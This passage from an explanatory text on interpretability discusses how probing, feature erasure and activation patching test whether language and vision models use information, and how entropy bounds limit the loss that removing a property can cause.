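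*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar gap in models that solve Sudoku, mazes and visual puzzles. Linear probes recovered many variables of each task, but removing the corresponding features either had little effect or did about as much damage as random controls.

A model can also use information at some layers and not at others. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), a language model reads a description of which objects are in which boxes, then an operation such as putting another object in a box. The researchers removed a probe's directions from one layer at a time. At a few early layers, this made the model leave out the new object but still list the others.

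Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. It tests whether information is enough to produce a behaviour, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, whereas erasure tests whether the model needs the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in vision transformers that count objects, probes could read the count from the objects' final-layer vectors, but patching those vectors didn't affect the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count, so a weak probe result doesn't prove that a vector is unimportant.

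A model can also use decodable information for a purpose the researcher doesn't expect. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) swapped hidden states during a model's written reasoning. This often changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. A probe that predicts the final answer from such a state may partly be detecting which answer the model will mention next. The paper describes the experiment as exploratory, and no limit was set in advance for how small an effect would count as none.

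### What an entropy estimate adds

An entropy estimate can check whether the removal worked. If the altered vector R′ has no information about the property, no probe's expected loss can fall below H(Y). A linear probe isn't enough for this check. In the exclusive-or example, the linear V-information is zero from the start, so a linear eraser has nothing to remove, yet the next layer can still compute the answer. More flexible probes are therefore worth trying, including ones that resemble the model's later layers. Even with these, a high loss doesn't show that the information is gone, because a probe's expected loss is only an upper bound on H(Y|R′).

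Estimating the conditional entropy of several other properties before and after erasure can reveal unintended damage. Suppose that erasing part of speech also removes 2 bits of information about the word's identity. A drop in word accuracy then doesn't show that the model was using part of speech, because the loss of information about the word's identity could have caused the drop.

Entropy also limits how much harm the loss of a property can do. Let W be the word that the model has to predict, and suppose that R′ and Y together contain everything that R revealed about W. For an ideal predictor, the rise in loss is then at most

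H(W|R′) − H(W|R′,Y) = I(W;Y|R′) ≤ H(Y)

Removing a property that carries 2 bits of information can raise an ideal predictor's loss by at most 2 bits per word. If the loss rises by more than that, the erasure removed something else, or the model's later layers can't process the altered vectors properly.

The results of Elazar and colleagues appear to exceed this limit. They report the KL divergence between BERT's word probabilities before and after erasure, which equals the average rise in loss if the original probabilities were accurate. Erasing part-of-speech information gave a divergence of 7.63, but the 45 tags have an entropy of at most 5.49 bits, or 3.81 nats. Losing the tags can't explain the whole effect, whether the 7.63 is in bits or nats. When the researchers gave the correct tags back and retrained the output layer, accuracy recovered to 92.7%, so much of the damage probably came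 from an output layer that no longer suited the altered vectors.

*Probing via Prompting* directly measures how important a property is to GPT-2's text prediction, by removing the attention heads the model most needs for that property and recording the rise in loss. Removing the heads for named entities raised the loss most, by 4.22, and the properties ranked differently by importance than by probe accuracy. But each test removed 96 of the model's 144 heads, and the paper acknowledges that these heads also do much else. Comparing each rise with the property's entropy would give a minimum for how much of the rise has another cause.
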